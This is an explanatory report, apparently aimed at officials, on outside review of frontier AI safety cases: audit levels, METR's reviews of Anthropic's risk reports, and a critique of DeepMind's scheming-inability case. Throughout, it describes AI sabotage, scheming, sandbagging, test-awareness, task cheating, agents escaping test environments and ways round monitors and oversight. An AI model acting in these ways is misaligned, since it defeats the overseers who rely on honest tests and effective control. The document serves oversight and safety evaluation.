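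AAL-2 auditors check that for themselves and verify most or all of the safety case. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, read the records of past decisions, and ask staff whether managers follow the written rules. This should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

At AAL-3 the audit becomes ongoing. The auditors can investigate anything that concerns them, watch major training runs and releases as they happen, and withdraw a finding when the facts change. Someone other than the company must fund the audit, and an oversight body receives the full reports and can inspect the auditors' work.

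AAL-4 borrows from arms control. Several teams, none chosen by another, would assume the company is trying to cheat and would check its chips and records for hidden training runs. Such an audit might one day support an agreement between the United States and China. Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part because they have the legal powers and secret information needed.

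They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more. In January 2026, they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. An official who has to decide about a dangerous model should want at least AAL-2, because it is the lowest level at which the auditors see the unredacted safety case and do most of the checking themselves.

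The levels apply to companies as well as models. An audit of Heron could be entirely correct while Northgate's engineers used a stronger internal model with no safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. If an official appoints a reviewer to examine one release, the reviewer may not have the right to ask about other models, so the terms of appointment should grant that right.

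Developers have some good reasons to limit a reviewer's access. A leak of Heron's weights would let a criminal run the model without any safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors should get only the minimum information they need. It is hard to settle who should decide what they need, because a reviewer often can't tell that a document matters until it has read it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate reason, as financial auditors already do.

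Some practical measures make deep access less risky. Reviewers can work in the company's offices or on monitored laptops, or divide the work so that no one person sees everything. When companies merge, "clean teams" read both sides' secrets but stay out of commercial decisions, and a reviewer that examines several rival developers could work the same way. Testers can also use a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides the model's weights from the testers and the tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

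Attackers also target reviewers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An official should check a reviewer's security before giving it Northgate's secrets.

### What the reviewer may publish

In an approval system, the official is the most important reader of the review and should get all of it, unredacted. Brundage and colleagues propose giving full reports to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and publishing a summarised or redacted version. A public version lets other experts find mistakes and makes it harder for an official to ignore an awkward finding.

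Companies have controlled the publication of reviews in several ways. The strongest is a veto over the whole review, which Anthropic held over METR's reviews in the spring of 2026. A right to redact gives the company less control, but how much less depends on its scope. Under its October arrangement with METR, Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may describe the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified, as UA.News explains.

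Anthropic has set up three tiers of outside assessor, and so far only METR is in the top tier, which gives access on these terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where assessors do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval. How much "independent experts" knew when they assessed a model, and whether they could publish freely, therefore depends on their tier.

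### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports, which serve much of the same purpose as a safety case but lack its formal structure. METR has reviewed parts of these reports since 2025, and its reviews are the best public record of how reviewer access works in practice.

| METR's review | Period | Main redactions | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on sabotage | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Small passages of Anthropic's report | Agreed that the risk was low |
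| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | Five passages of Anthropic's report, one rewording in METR's review | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak |
| Automated research, February report | 6 March to 8 May 2026 | None in METR's review | Agreed that the risk was very low, but not that the report showed it |
| Automated research, August report | 12 August to 5 November 2026 | Much of the most informative evidence | Found that the public report understated how fast AI was speeding up research |

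#### The 2025 pilot

The pilot dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an external review by METR.

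According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the full report, a draft of the internal review and samples of test data, and could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous skill.

One of these questions led to a correction. Anthropic's argument relied partly on monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If training rewards a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to keep bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that its training had put only negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.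 Nothing suggests that Anthropic had lied, but its internal process had not caught the mistake.

METR made little progress on other checks. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but had completed only one interview by the time of publication. It also could not directly verify the company's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from the older model to the newer one.

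METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that the model, Claude Opus 4, could in theory pursue bad aims almost by instinct, without writing down any reasoning for a monitor to catch. Anthropic revised the report to address many of METR's other criticisms, and the number of issues in METR's review fell from 23 to 12.

Anthropic decided what to redact and asked METR to comment publicly on those decisions. METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions, so it could confirm that the public report marked every cut and tell readers whether the missing passages mattered. It judged the cuts justified. It also persuaded Anthropic to tell readers more about the evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor.

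#### Two reviews in spring 2026

METR took about a month to review Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) records that METR asked more than two dozen follow-up questions and had a draft after two weeks. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant and six minor criticisms.

Anthropic's private answers to METR did not always help its case. The company said that one of its tests of covert sabotage had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. That made METR slightly less worried about the result, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected mistakes.

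METR was unconvinced by the claim that Opus 4.6 very probably could not hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it, and METR thought Anthropic had not investigated this enough. The model had also cheated on tasks more often than its predecessor in METR's own trials, although METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

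The next review concerned the risk of a catastrophe from a model that automates scientific research. Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not yet replace even its entry-level researchers. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in the survey. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50%, so a respondent who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as evidence that the risk was very low.

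Five of the 16 participants initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly. METR (2026) published two versions of its review, one on the report as it stood and one on the corrections it expected from Anthropic, so readers can see what the criticism changed.

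METR concluded that the risk was very low but that the evidence in the report was inadequate to establish this. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. METR agreed because of its own tests and because the model had been public for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

An official who has to decide before release would not have that second kind of evidence. If Northgate submitted a case like this one, its conclusion would probably be true but the document wouldn't support it, so the official should ask for better evidence before approving anything. METR's final "agree" is a judgement about whether the conclusion is true. The official also needs a judgement about whether the safety case supports that conclusion, and the terms of appointment should require the reviewer to give the two separately.

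#### The autumn of 2026

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low in its August report. Misaligned models pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR published a review of the report's section on this risk on 20 October and a review of its section on automated research on 5 November. With the second review, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, for which it had spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff.

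METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI itself. METR had also read the private version of the August report, and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

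METR saw more in this review than in any earlier one, but it could disclose less of what it saw. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the investigation's results. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR said the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal, given the stakes. It added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

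Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR. This is a fair reason to withhold the details from the public, but not from a government official with a security clearance.

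McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could say so publicly, but it could not make Anthropic act on it.

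### Can a reviewer be independent if it needs the company's goodwill?

Critics can point out that Anthropic invited METR, decided what it could see and, in the spring, could have blocked its reviews. METR charges no fees, but its research depends on AI companies giving it access to their models and free use of them. A reviewer in that position may hold back criticism if it knows that a harsh report might be its last. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that a separate pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", even though the participating companies had no right to approve the publication.

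METR's record is a partial answer. While Anthropic held a veto, METR wrote that the company's evidence was inadequate, and Anthropic let it publish. Six months later, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR said that a public report had understated the pace of AI research. Anthropic had also allowed METR to tell people throughout the spring that reviews were under way, so people would have noticed a veto. Any contract that leaves the company a veto should include this safeguard, which takes almost no effort.

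But the published reviews don't show which questions a reviewer decided not to press, or which companies never invited a reviewer. Anthropic may also be unusually willing to accept criticism, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what a less willing developer would do. METR agreed in each of the first three reviews that the risk was low. That may well have been correct, but it means nobody has seen what happens when a reviewer with this kind of access tells a company that its model is too dangerous to release.

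A reviewer could avoid depending on the developer by using only public documents, as the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming safety case did. They needed nobody's permission, but a reviewer without inside access could not have found Anthropic's mistake about training pressure. For now, most of the evidence is available only through the developer.

Anthropic compares its new arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners in the largest banks. The comparison leaves out the most important difference, which is that bank examiners work for the regulator and the bank can't remove them, while the six METR staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic wants them there.

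A law could reduce a reviewer's dependence on the company by giving the reviewer a right of access, letting the official assign the reviewer, and allowing only narrow redactions in the public version. METR's staff could then do much the same work, but Anthropic would have no say in whether they came back. Until there is such a law, an official can still treat these reviews as useful evidence, especially when they criticise the company, since a reviewer that depends on a company has little reason to invent faults. The official should be more cautious about a favourable review and ask what the reviewer requested but did not get.

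## Examining the argument and the evidence

In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is probably the fullest public account of an outside review of an AI safety case of this kind. The reviewers, Barrett and colleagues, saw much less of DeepMind's evidence than METR saw of Anthropic's, but they describe each step of their work, including one they found only partly useful, so another team could follow the same method.

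### DeepMind's argument

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues set out the case as an inability argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They supposed that Gemini's aims might be bad and argued that it lacked the skills to act on them. They did not try to prove that its aims were good, which would be much harder.

The argument is about two skills: stealth, the ability to get around oversight without anyone noticing, and situational awareness, the ability to work out the relevant facts about one's own deployment and use them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of each. In the stealth test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the rules, but an automatic check sometimes looks for violations and penalises them. In the situational awareness test, a settings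 file limits the length of the model's answers, and the model can finish its task only if it notices the limit and edits the file.

| What DeepMind claims | How DeepMind supports it |
|---|---|
| A misaligned model would need the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm | Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and AI will face comparable oversight |
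| It would also need at least basic situational awareness | Expert consensus |
| Gemini does not have that much stealth | Five tests, with human scores for comparison |
| Gemini does not have basic situational awareness | Eleven tests |

DeepMind's argument depends on the claim that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. If that is true, DeepMind only has to show that Gemini lacks one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven situational awareness challenges, and DeepMind concluded that it was not competent enough at either skill.

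Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for stating this safety case's argument clearly, releasing the tests for others to use and listing many of the argument's weaknesses itself. Few developers do any of this as explicitly when they publicly justify a release. DeepMind's openness partly explains why the reviewers found so much to criticise.

### How the reviewers worked

The team used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's framework in which steps should be deductive, and a notation called claims, arguments, evidence (CAE). A CAE diagram has the same parts as the table for the invented model Heron, with the top-level claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, and it also labels each part.

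The labels help when a case has dozens of parts. The top-level claim is C1 and its sub-claims are C1.1 and C1.2. The reviewers labelled their first doubt about C1.1 as D1.1-1, so anyone reading the diagram can see which claim it concerns.

Assurance 2.0 also uses the term "theory" for a general explanation of why a method of assurance works. Northgate relies on one when it says that practice tasks can stand in for real control software. A reviewer should ask whether the theory is sound and whether its conditions hold in this case. The aim is indefeasible confidence, a demanding standard which means that no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

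Six people did the review. Each first read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down their doubts, so that the group would not settle on one person's view. Together they spotted many of the problems the review eventually identified at this stage, and those with more experience of AI and safety work spotted more. An official who can't get a full review should therefore still ask a few experienced people for a quick independent reading.

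The reviewers also tried to show that Gemini was unsafe to deploy, to offset any confirmation bias on DeepMind's part. This is a good way to find faults, but it doesn't produce a balanced estimate of the risk.

### What is the case for, and what does it claim?

A reviewer needs to know which decision the safety case supports, because a case for releasing a model needs better evidence than a research paper that tries out a method. The team could not tell which of the two DeepMind had written. Its members each listed possible purposes, 14 in all, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation.

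DeepMind's documents left it unclear whether the safety case was meant to support a deployment. The summary that the company published with Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the safety case. But the September 2025 edition of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its policy on severe risks, called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and illustrative, and did not tie them to explicit criteria for accepting risk. The reviewers judged the paper as if a deployment depended on it. That was useful for testing their method, but it may have been too harsh on DeepMind if the paper was only ever research.

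The top-level claim in DeepMind's diagram was that "AI model X in deployment Y could not cause severe harm", whether or not the model's aims were bad. DeepMind left the model and the deployment as placeholders, and its evidence covered only particular models in a loosely described internal setting. Northgate's claim about Heron specifies the users, the harm and the period.

DeepMind also claimed more in the diagram than in the text. In the text, it usually wrote about severe harm through scheming and called the models "almost certainly incapable" of it. In the diagram, it claimed that a misaligned model "could not" cause severe harm, through scheming or otherwise. Barrett and colleagues understood from DeepMind that it had chosen the broader claim on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind would then have to defend that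 claim, which takes much more evidence.

DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They based it on New York's RAISE Act and a scale that Britain's National Protective Security Authority uses. These figures are reasonable, but by setting the threshold, the reviewers partly defined the claim they were testing.

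### The system and its setting

The next step is to describe what the developer will deploy. DeepMind mostly treated this as a model that takes in text and produces text, with people watching over it. The reviewers drew up a fuller description with 11 components. Two are human roles, the person who sets the task and the person who can review or stop the work. Three manage the work by planning steps, assembling the model's instructions and storing its memory. Five control and carry out the system's actions, and these include the tools it can use, the monitors and the logs. The last is the language model itself, which the reviewers think is the only component DeepMind tested.

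This matters because the other components can supply a skill the model lacks. Gemini may be bad at working out where it is running, but an engineer could paste that information into its instructions, or the information could build up in its memory over many sessions. A sequence of harmless-looking actions might also get past a monitor that checks them one at a time, so the model would need less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

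The criticism is a little too strong. DeepMind ran its tests with extra software that helped the model plan and reflect, and gave it 50 attempts at each task. But the tests mostly took place in a single session and did not reproduce the memory, permissions and monitors of a real deployment. If Google planned to deploy Gemini with these, tests without them are weaker evidence of what it could do.

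DeepMind said the case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within DeepMind or across Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. A coding assistant could do far more damage if engineers used it to change Android or Chrome, each of which has billions of users, than if only one research team used it. Without knowing which meaning DeepMind intended, the reviewers could not tell whether the evidence was strong enough.

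### Routes to severe harm

After describing the system, the team asked how it could cause severe harm. They wanted to make their own list before relying on DeepMind's, which covered sabotage of code, research and decisions. They worked out four routes to severe harm in detail.

| Route | An example | Does the model need the two skills? | How plausible the reviewers found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misaligned model weakens safeguards, and a later model exploits the gap | It loosens the pass mark in a safety test while maintaining the code | Probably situational awareness, but not necessarily stealth | Low to moderate, and rising |
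| Staff rely on AI until they no longer understand their own systems | A coding agent gradually takes over from senior engineers | Neither | High, without strong oversight |
| A misaligned model attacks directly | It combines small permitted actions until it can switch off a safeguard | Some of both, though its surroundings may supply part | Low to medium-high, depending on the target |
| An employee gives a model too much access by mistake | A test environment contains real passwords and an open internet connection | Neither, though both would help | Moderate |

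Two of the routes need neither skill, so Gemini could fail all of DeepMind's tests and still be involved in a disaster. This is a good objection to the broad claim in the diagram. But DeepMind could answer that an employee's mistake is not scheming, and that another safety case should cover it. If DeepMind narrowed its claim to scheming, only the first and third routes would still count against it.

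The plausibility ratings are judgements by people who had never seen DeepMind's internal systems, not measurements of how often such events happen. The mistaken-access route is the most credible, because AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have already broken out of test environments.

### How much rigour does the case need?

Safety engineers demand stronger evidence when more is at stake. Barrett and colleagues judged the stakes by three factors that carmakers also use: how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. DeepMind had not published such an analysis.

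Severity was high by definition because the case was about severe harm. Exposure was large if the model could affect Google's products, and substantial even if only DeepMind used it. Control was uncertain because scheming is covert, and people can't easily stop something they haven't noticed. The reviewers concluded that the case needed a very high level of rigour. In cars or aircraft, a similar result would call for a formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and several independent kinds of evidence.

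DeepMind had published no numerical target and relied almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour. The reviewers attribute this more to the state of the field than to any special failing at DeepMind. An official would still have to decide how to respond, because applying aviation's standard in full today would probably mean refusing to approve any frontier model.

### Testing the logic

Two of the reviewers then went through the argument claim by claim, each taking a different part and criticising the other's work. They also checked the argument against the rules of CAE and found undefined terms, missing side claims, and evidence attached to claims with no explanation of why it supported them.

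Some of these faults are matters of form. Robin Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0 and co-wrote the review, which helps explain why the team judged DeepMind by that framework. But a missing side claim is a real problem in any notation if nobody can explain why the step is valid. DeepMind needed to explain, for instance, why a model that fails at a simulated customer support job could not sabotage code.

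The reviewers listed 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted 10 of them. It had acknowledged that a model may act faster than its human overseers can follow, or write code too advanced for them to understand. It had also acknowledged that it had few human scores to compare with, and that these varied a lot. The company still said the case would hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risk these doubts left or give a reason for accepting that risk.

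Listing one's own defeaters is honest and makes a reviewer's job easier, but it does not resolve them.

One of the reviewers' recommendations is less convincing. They object that DeepMind needed to show only that Gemini lacked one of two skills, stealth or situational awareness, and they want it to show that Gemini lacks both. DeepMind's logic is valid, because if severe harm requires both skills, lacking one is enough to prevent it. The reviewers' underlying doubt is whether severe harm does require both. Showing that Gemini lacks both would add a margin of safety, but it would not help when an employee makes a mistake, because harm may then require neither skill.

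#### Can people under ordinary oversight cause severe harm?

DeepMind based its claim about stealth on a comparison with human employees. It said that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The diagram listed threat modelling and examples as support for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of general reasoning. They then looked for counter-examples.

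On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases someone made a change to an important system and the ordinary checks did not stop it, even though nobody was hiding anything.

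Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike outage does meet the threshold, so it refutes DeepMind's claim as worded.

It is less clear how much we can learn about sabotage from these accidents. DeepMind was thinking of employees who mean to do harm, and a company may be better at catching them than at catching honest mistakes. But a saboteur could submit a harmful change that looks like an honest mistake, and would then need little stealth. The accidents show that one bad change can get through, but not that a model could reliably get one through or identify which change would do the most damage.

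The reviewers mention a better example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost billions of euros on a trader's unauthorised bets. The trader acted deliberately and hid the bets from the bank's controls, which is much closer to what DeepMind was worried about. DeepMind could reply that this took unusual skill at deception, but it would then need to say how much skill counts as "top human-level".

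The claim about situational awareness also had weak support. DeepMind cited two works as evidence that experts agree severe harm requires it. The reviewers found that these works supported the idea that a model needs some situational awareness to scheme. Neither established that "basic" awareness was the right threshold, and one described failures that need no situational awareness, such as a model learning to exploit flaws in its reward.

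### Weighing the evidence

Even if DeepMind were right about the skills that harm requires, it would still have to show that Gemini lacked at least one of them. Its evidence was that Gemini did badly on most of the tests. The reviewers asked how much more likely this result would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false.

A likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. If C is the claim and E is the evidence, the ratio is:

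P(E given C) ÷ P(E given not C)

P means probability. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is useless, because it was equally likely whether the claim is true or false. The further the ratio is above 1, the more strongly the evidence supports the claim.

The figures in this example are invented. Let C be the claim that Gemini lacks the stealth it would need to cause severe harm in real use, and let E be its poor results on the stealth tests. If C is true, E is almost certain, with a probability of, say, 0.95. If C is false, Gemini might still do badly, because the tests may not resemble real sabotage or because Gemini may be hiding its ability. Suppose the probability of E is then 0.5. The ratio of the two probabilities is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

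A reviewer who was 80% sure of C before seeing the results had odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 gives 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 7.6 / 8.6, or about 88%. The chance that Gemini has the dangerous skill has only fallen from 20% to about 12%.

The same results give much stronger support to a narrower claim, that Gemini is bad at tasks like the ones in DeepMind's tests. If that claim were false, the probability of poor results would be low, say 0.1. The ratio would then be 9.5, and the same reviewer would go from 80% to about 97%.

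Barrett and colleagues found much the same pattern but expressed it in words, using five ratings: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation. These ratings describe how far the evidence supports a claim, not how likely the claim is to be true.

| Claim | Rating |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate confirmation |
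| Gemini does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the situational awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini fails the situational awareness tests | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak confirmation |

The best evidence about stealth came from two tests. In one, the model had to do something forbidden and hide the evidence. In the other, it had to word prohibited content so that an automatic monitor would not detect it. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both than Gemini did. The customer support test was weaker evidence, because a model could also fail it by planning poorly.

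The other two stealth tests gave weak evidence against DeepMind's claim. Gemini succeeded about 44% of the time when it had to steer a person towards a bad decision without being caught, and about 35% of the time when it had to find a gap in a pattern of oversight. Humans performed similarly on both tests. The reviewers make a fair point that the bad-decision test measures persuasion as much as stealth, but persuading a supervisor is also a way around oversight.

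The reviewers counted the eleven situational awareness tests as only about three distinct tests. Nine checked whether the model could notice that it had to change a settings file, one involved a broken tool, and one involved finding information in logs. A model that understood its situation could also fail because it was bad at using the tools.

#### Why the reviewers published no numbers

The reviewers considered reporting likelihood ratios but decided against it because they thought the probabilities would be too subjective. Nobody can look up how often a model with dangerous stealth would fail DeepMind's tests, and choosing 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the invented example would give a ratio of about 1.2, which is barely any evidence.

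The tests also overlap. Suppose each of the eleven situational awareness tests had a ratio of 1.9. If the reviewer treated them as independent and multiplied all eleven ratios together, the combined ratio would be about 1,165, which would raise a belief of 80% to 99.98%. If the reviewer counted them as only three distinct tests, the combined ratio would be about 6.9 and the belief would rise to about 96%. The choice of how to count the same results would therefore determine whether the reviewer's remaining doubt was 4% or 0.02%.

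Their last reason was that the main dispute was about whether the tests measured the right thing, which more precise arithmetic would not settle. The two people who did the weighing said that it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but that the ratings were not directly useful. They recommend the exercise only if there is time.

This seems right for published reports. In private, rough numbers can still help a reviewer and a developer see where they disagree. If Northgate thinks a bad model would fail its tests one time in ten and the reviewer thinks five times in ten, they can discuss that difference directly.

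### Building counter-cases

A list of 20 defeaters does not show which ones matter most, so the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case is more limited than the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues propose, because it doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous.

The first counter-case was that DeepMind's tests could not establish what DeepMind wanted them to. Its most troubling point concerns sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model with good stealth and situational awareness might recognise a test of those skills and fail it on purpose. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes Gemini models correctly identifying some simulated scenarios as evaluations.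 They then usually behaved more safely, though sometimes worse. This makes a poor result weaker evidence that the model lacks these skills, though it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro sandbagged.

The reviewers also argued that testing a model from the outside can never provide enough assurance for a system this critical. Other industries typically aim for a probability of disastrous failure of around one in a billion. Even if the attempts were independent, a model that failed a task 50 times out of 50 could still have a success rate of almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about three billion failures in a row. DeepMind never promised such a figure, but the comparison is relevant because it claimed that the model "could not" cause severe harm.

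The second counter-case challenged the assumption that people would oversee Gemini at least as closely as they oversee each other. DeepMind did not say who would review the model's work, how quickly they could step in or who could switch it off. An AI can produce more code than anyone can read, and overseers may get tired, trust the model too much or be persuaded by it. The monitoring systems may also contain AI-written code.

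This counter-case is probably the most useful of the three, because DeepMind could respond to it with evidence. DeepMind could hide harmful changes among ordinary ones and measure how many its reviewers catch, much as Northgate uses mock attackers. It could then narrow the claim to deployments with that level of oversight. The safety case would become partly a control argument, which it arguably was already because it relied so heavily on human oversight.

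In the third counter-case, the reviewers argued that someone must check the company as well as test its product. Test results for one version may not apply to the next, as with Northgate's tests on last month's Heron. A model deployed internally might also interfere with the software that tests it. A developer under commercial pressure may relax its oversight once the safety case is finished. An auditor could examine all three problems, but a reviewer who has only the safety case cannot.

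The team could undermine DeepMind's conclusion with one strong argument, while DeepMind had to answer every objection. That is appropriate when the developer has the burden of proof, but it also means that a determined reviewer could write a counter-case against almost any AI system now in use. Some of the objections call for evidence that no developer can yet supply, such as proof that a model did not deliberately underperform on tests. A review is more useful to an official if it separates these objections from those the developer could resolve, for example by defining the deployment and testing the oversight.

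### Limits of the review and DeepMind's response

Barrett and colleagues worked almost entirely from public documents. DeepMind may have had a hazard analysis, a system description or evidence about its oversight that it did not publish. When the reviewers say something is missing, they often mean it is missing from the public record. They also ran no tests, so they have no new evidence about what Gemini could do.

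The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Mary Phuong, lead author of DeepMind's paper, clarified the intended top-level claim before the project began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review reports no reply, and DeepMind appears not to have published one.

The review had only one round, and the reviewers got no answers to their findings. A short conversation might have resolved some of the defeaters. The reviewers also say that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Instead, they spent much of their time writing their own description of the system and list of routes to harm. An official can avoid this by refusing to start a review until the developer has named the decision, the deployment and the harm.

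It is unclear whether the safety case influenced the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google DeepMind used the same reasoning for its next model, Gemini 3 Pro. In November 2025 the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Outside testers had found that the model had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company responded that severe harm was very unlikely because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness.

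DeepMind still described this part of its assessment as exploratory, with no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. But it used the argument to explain why a worrying finding did not matter much, in a report that declared the model acceptable for deployment. That is enough reason to hold the argument to a higher standard than a research sketch, at least from Gemini 3 Pro onwards.

The tests now have a more formal role. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked capability level". If a model reaches that level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk from misalignment. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, DeepMind will treat its risk as acceptable. The company requires a safety case only at the higher "critical" levels, so it can now rely on results from tests like these without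 writing one. The framework came out a few days before the review and does not mention the reviewers' criticisms.

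## How an official reaches a decision

A review like the one of DeepMind's safety case ends with a list of doubts. Reviewers will probably still have doubts about most frontier models when the time for review runs out, and the approving official will have to decide anyway. Three American systems already separate the experts who check a technical argument from the official who acts on it. They cover nuclear material launched into space, cloud services for federal agencies, and autonomous weapons. Each has features worth copying for AI, but also lets an official approve something that a cautious reviewer would not.

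### What the official should receive

The official should get the whole safety case, even if it is 200 pages long and the official isn't expected to read it all, because staff can then check any summary against it. The official should then get the reviewer's opinion, which gives separate judgements on the conclusion and on the case. The developer's answers should accompany the opinion, because reviewers also make mistakes, and an official who reads only the review might not notice them. Barrett and colleagues, for example, asked DeepMind to prove more than its argument needed.

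The list of open defeaters is probably the most useful page. For each one, the official needs to know which claim it affects, whether the developer could resolve it and how long that would take.

The official also needs a plain statement of the residual risk. The rules for nuclear launches are a good model. They require every safety report to include a short summary of how likely an accident is to expose someone to more than a set dose of radiation, how many people might receive that dose, and how the dose compares with familiar exposures. A summary for Heron could state how many mock attacks got through, how many people depend on a typical water utility, and how much an amateur can already do without Heron. The reviewer should write this summary, or at least check it, since it may be the only part the official reads closely.

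Reviewers who disagree with their colleagues should be able to add a page of their own. In a joint report, one person's view that a model is dangerous can easily end up as "some uncertainty remains". A dissent is most helpful if the reviewer states what evidence would change their mind.

The official also needs an estimate of the benefits, which safety cases usually leave out. If water utilities could use Heron to find flaws in their own systems, a three-month delay would deprive them of that help. Northgate has an incentive to overstate the benefits because it sells Heron, so the official should also get an estimate from someone with no stake in selling it.

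### The possible decisions

| Decision | When it fits | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The reviewer has shown that an important claim is false, and the developer has no workable fix | Nothing, unless it submits a new case |
| Return for another round | The claim may be true, but the developer still has to produce the evidence | Answer the listed findings and resubmit |
| Approve for limited users or uses | The argument holds for some users or uses but not for others | Deploy to those only |
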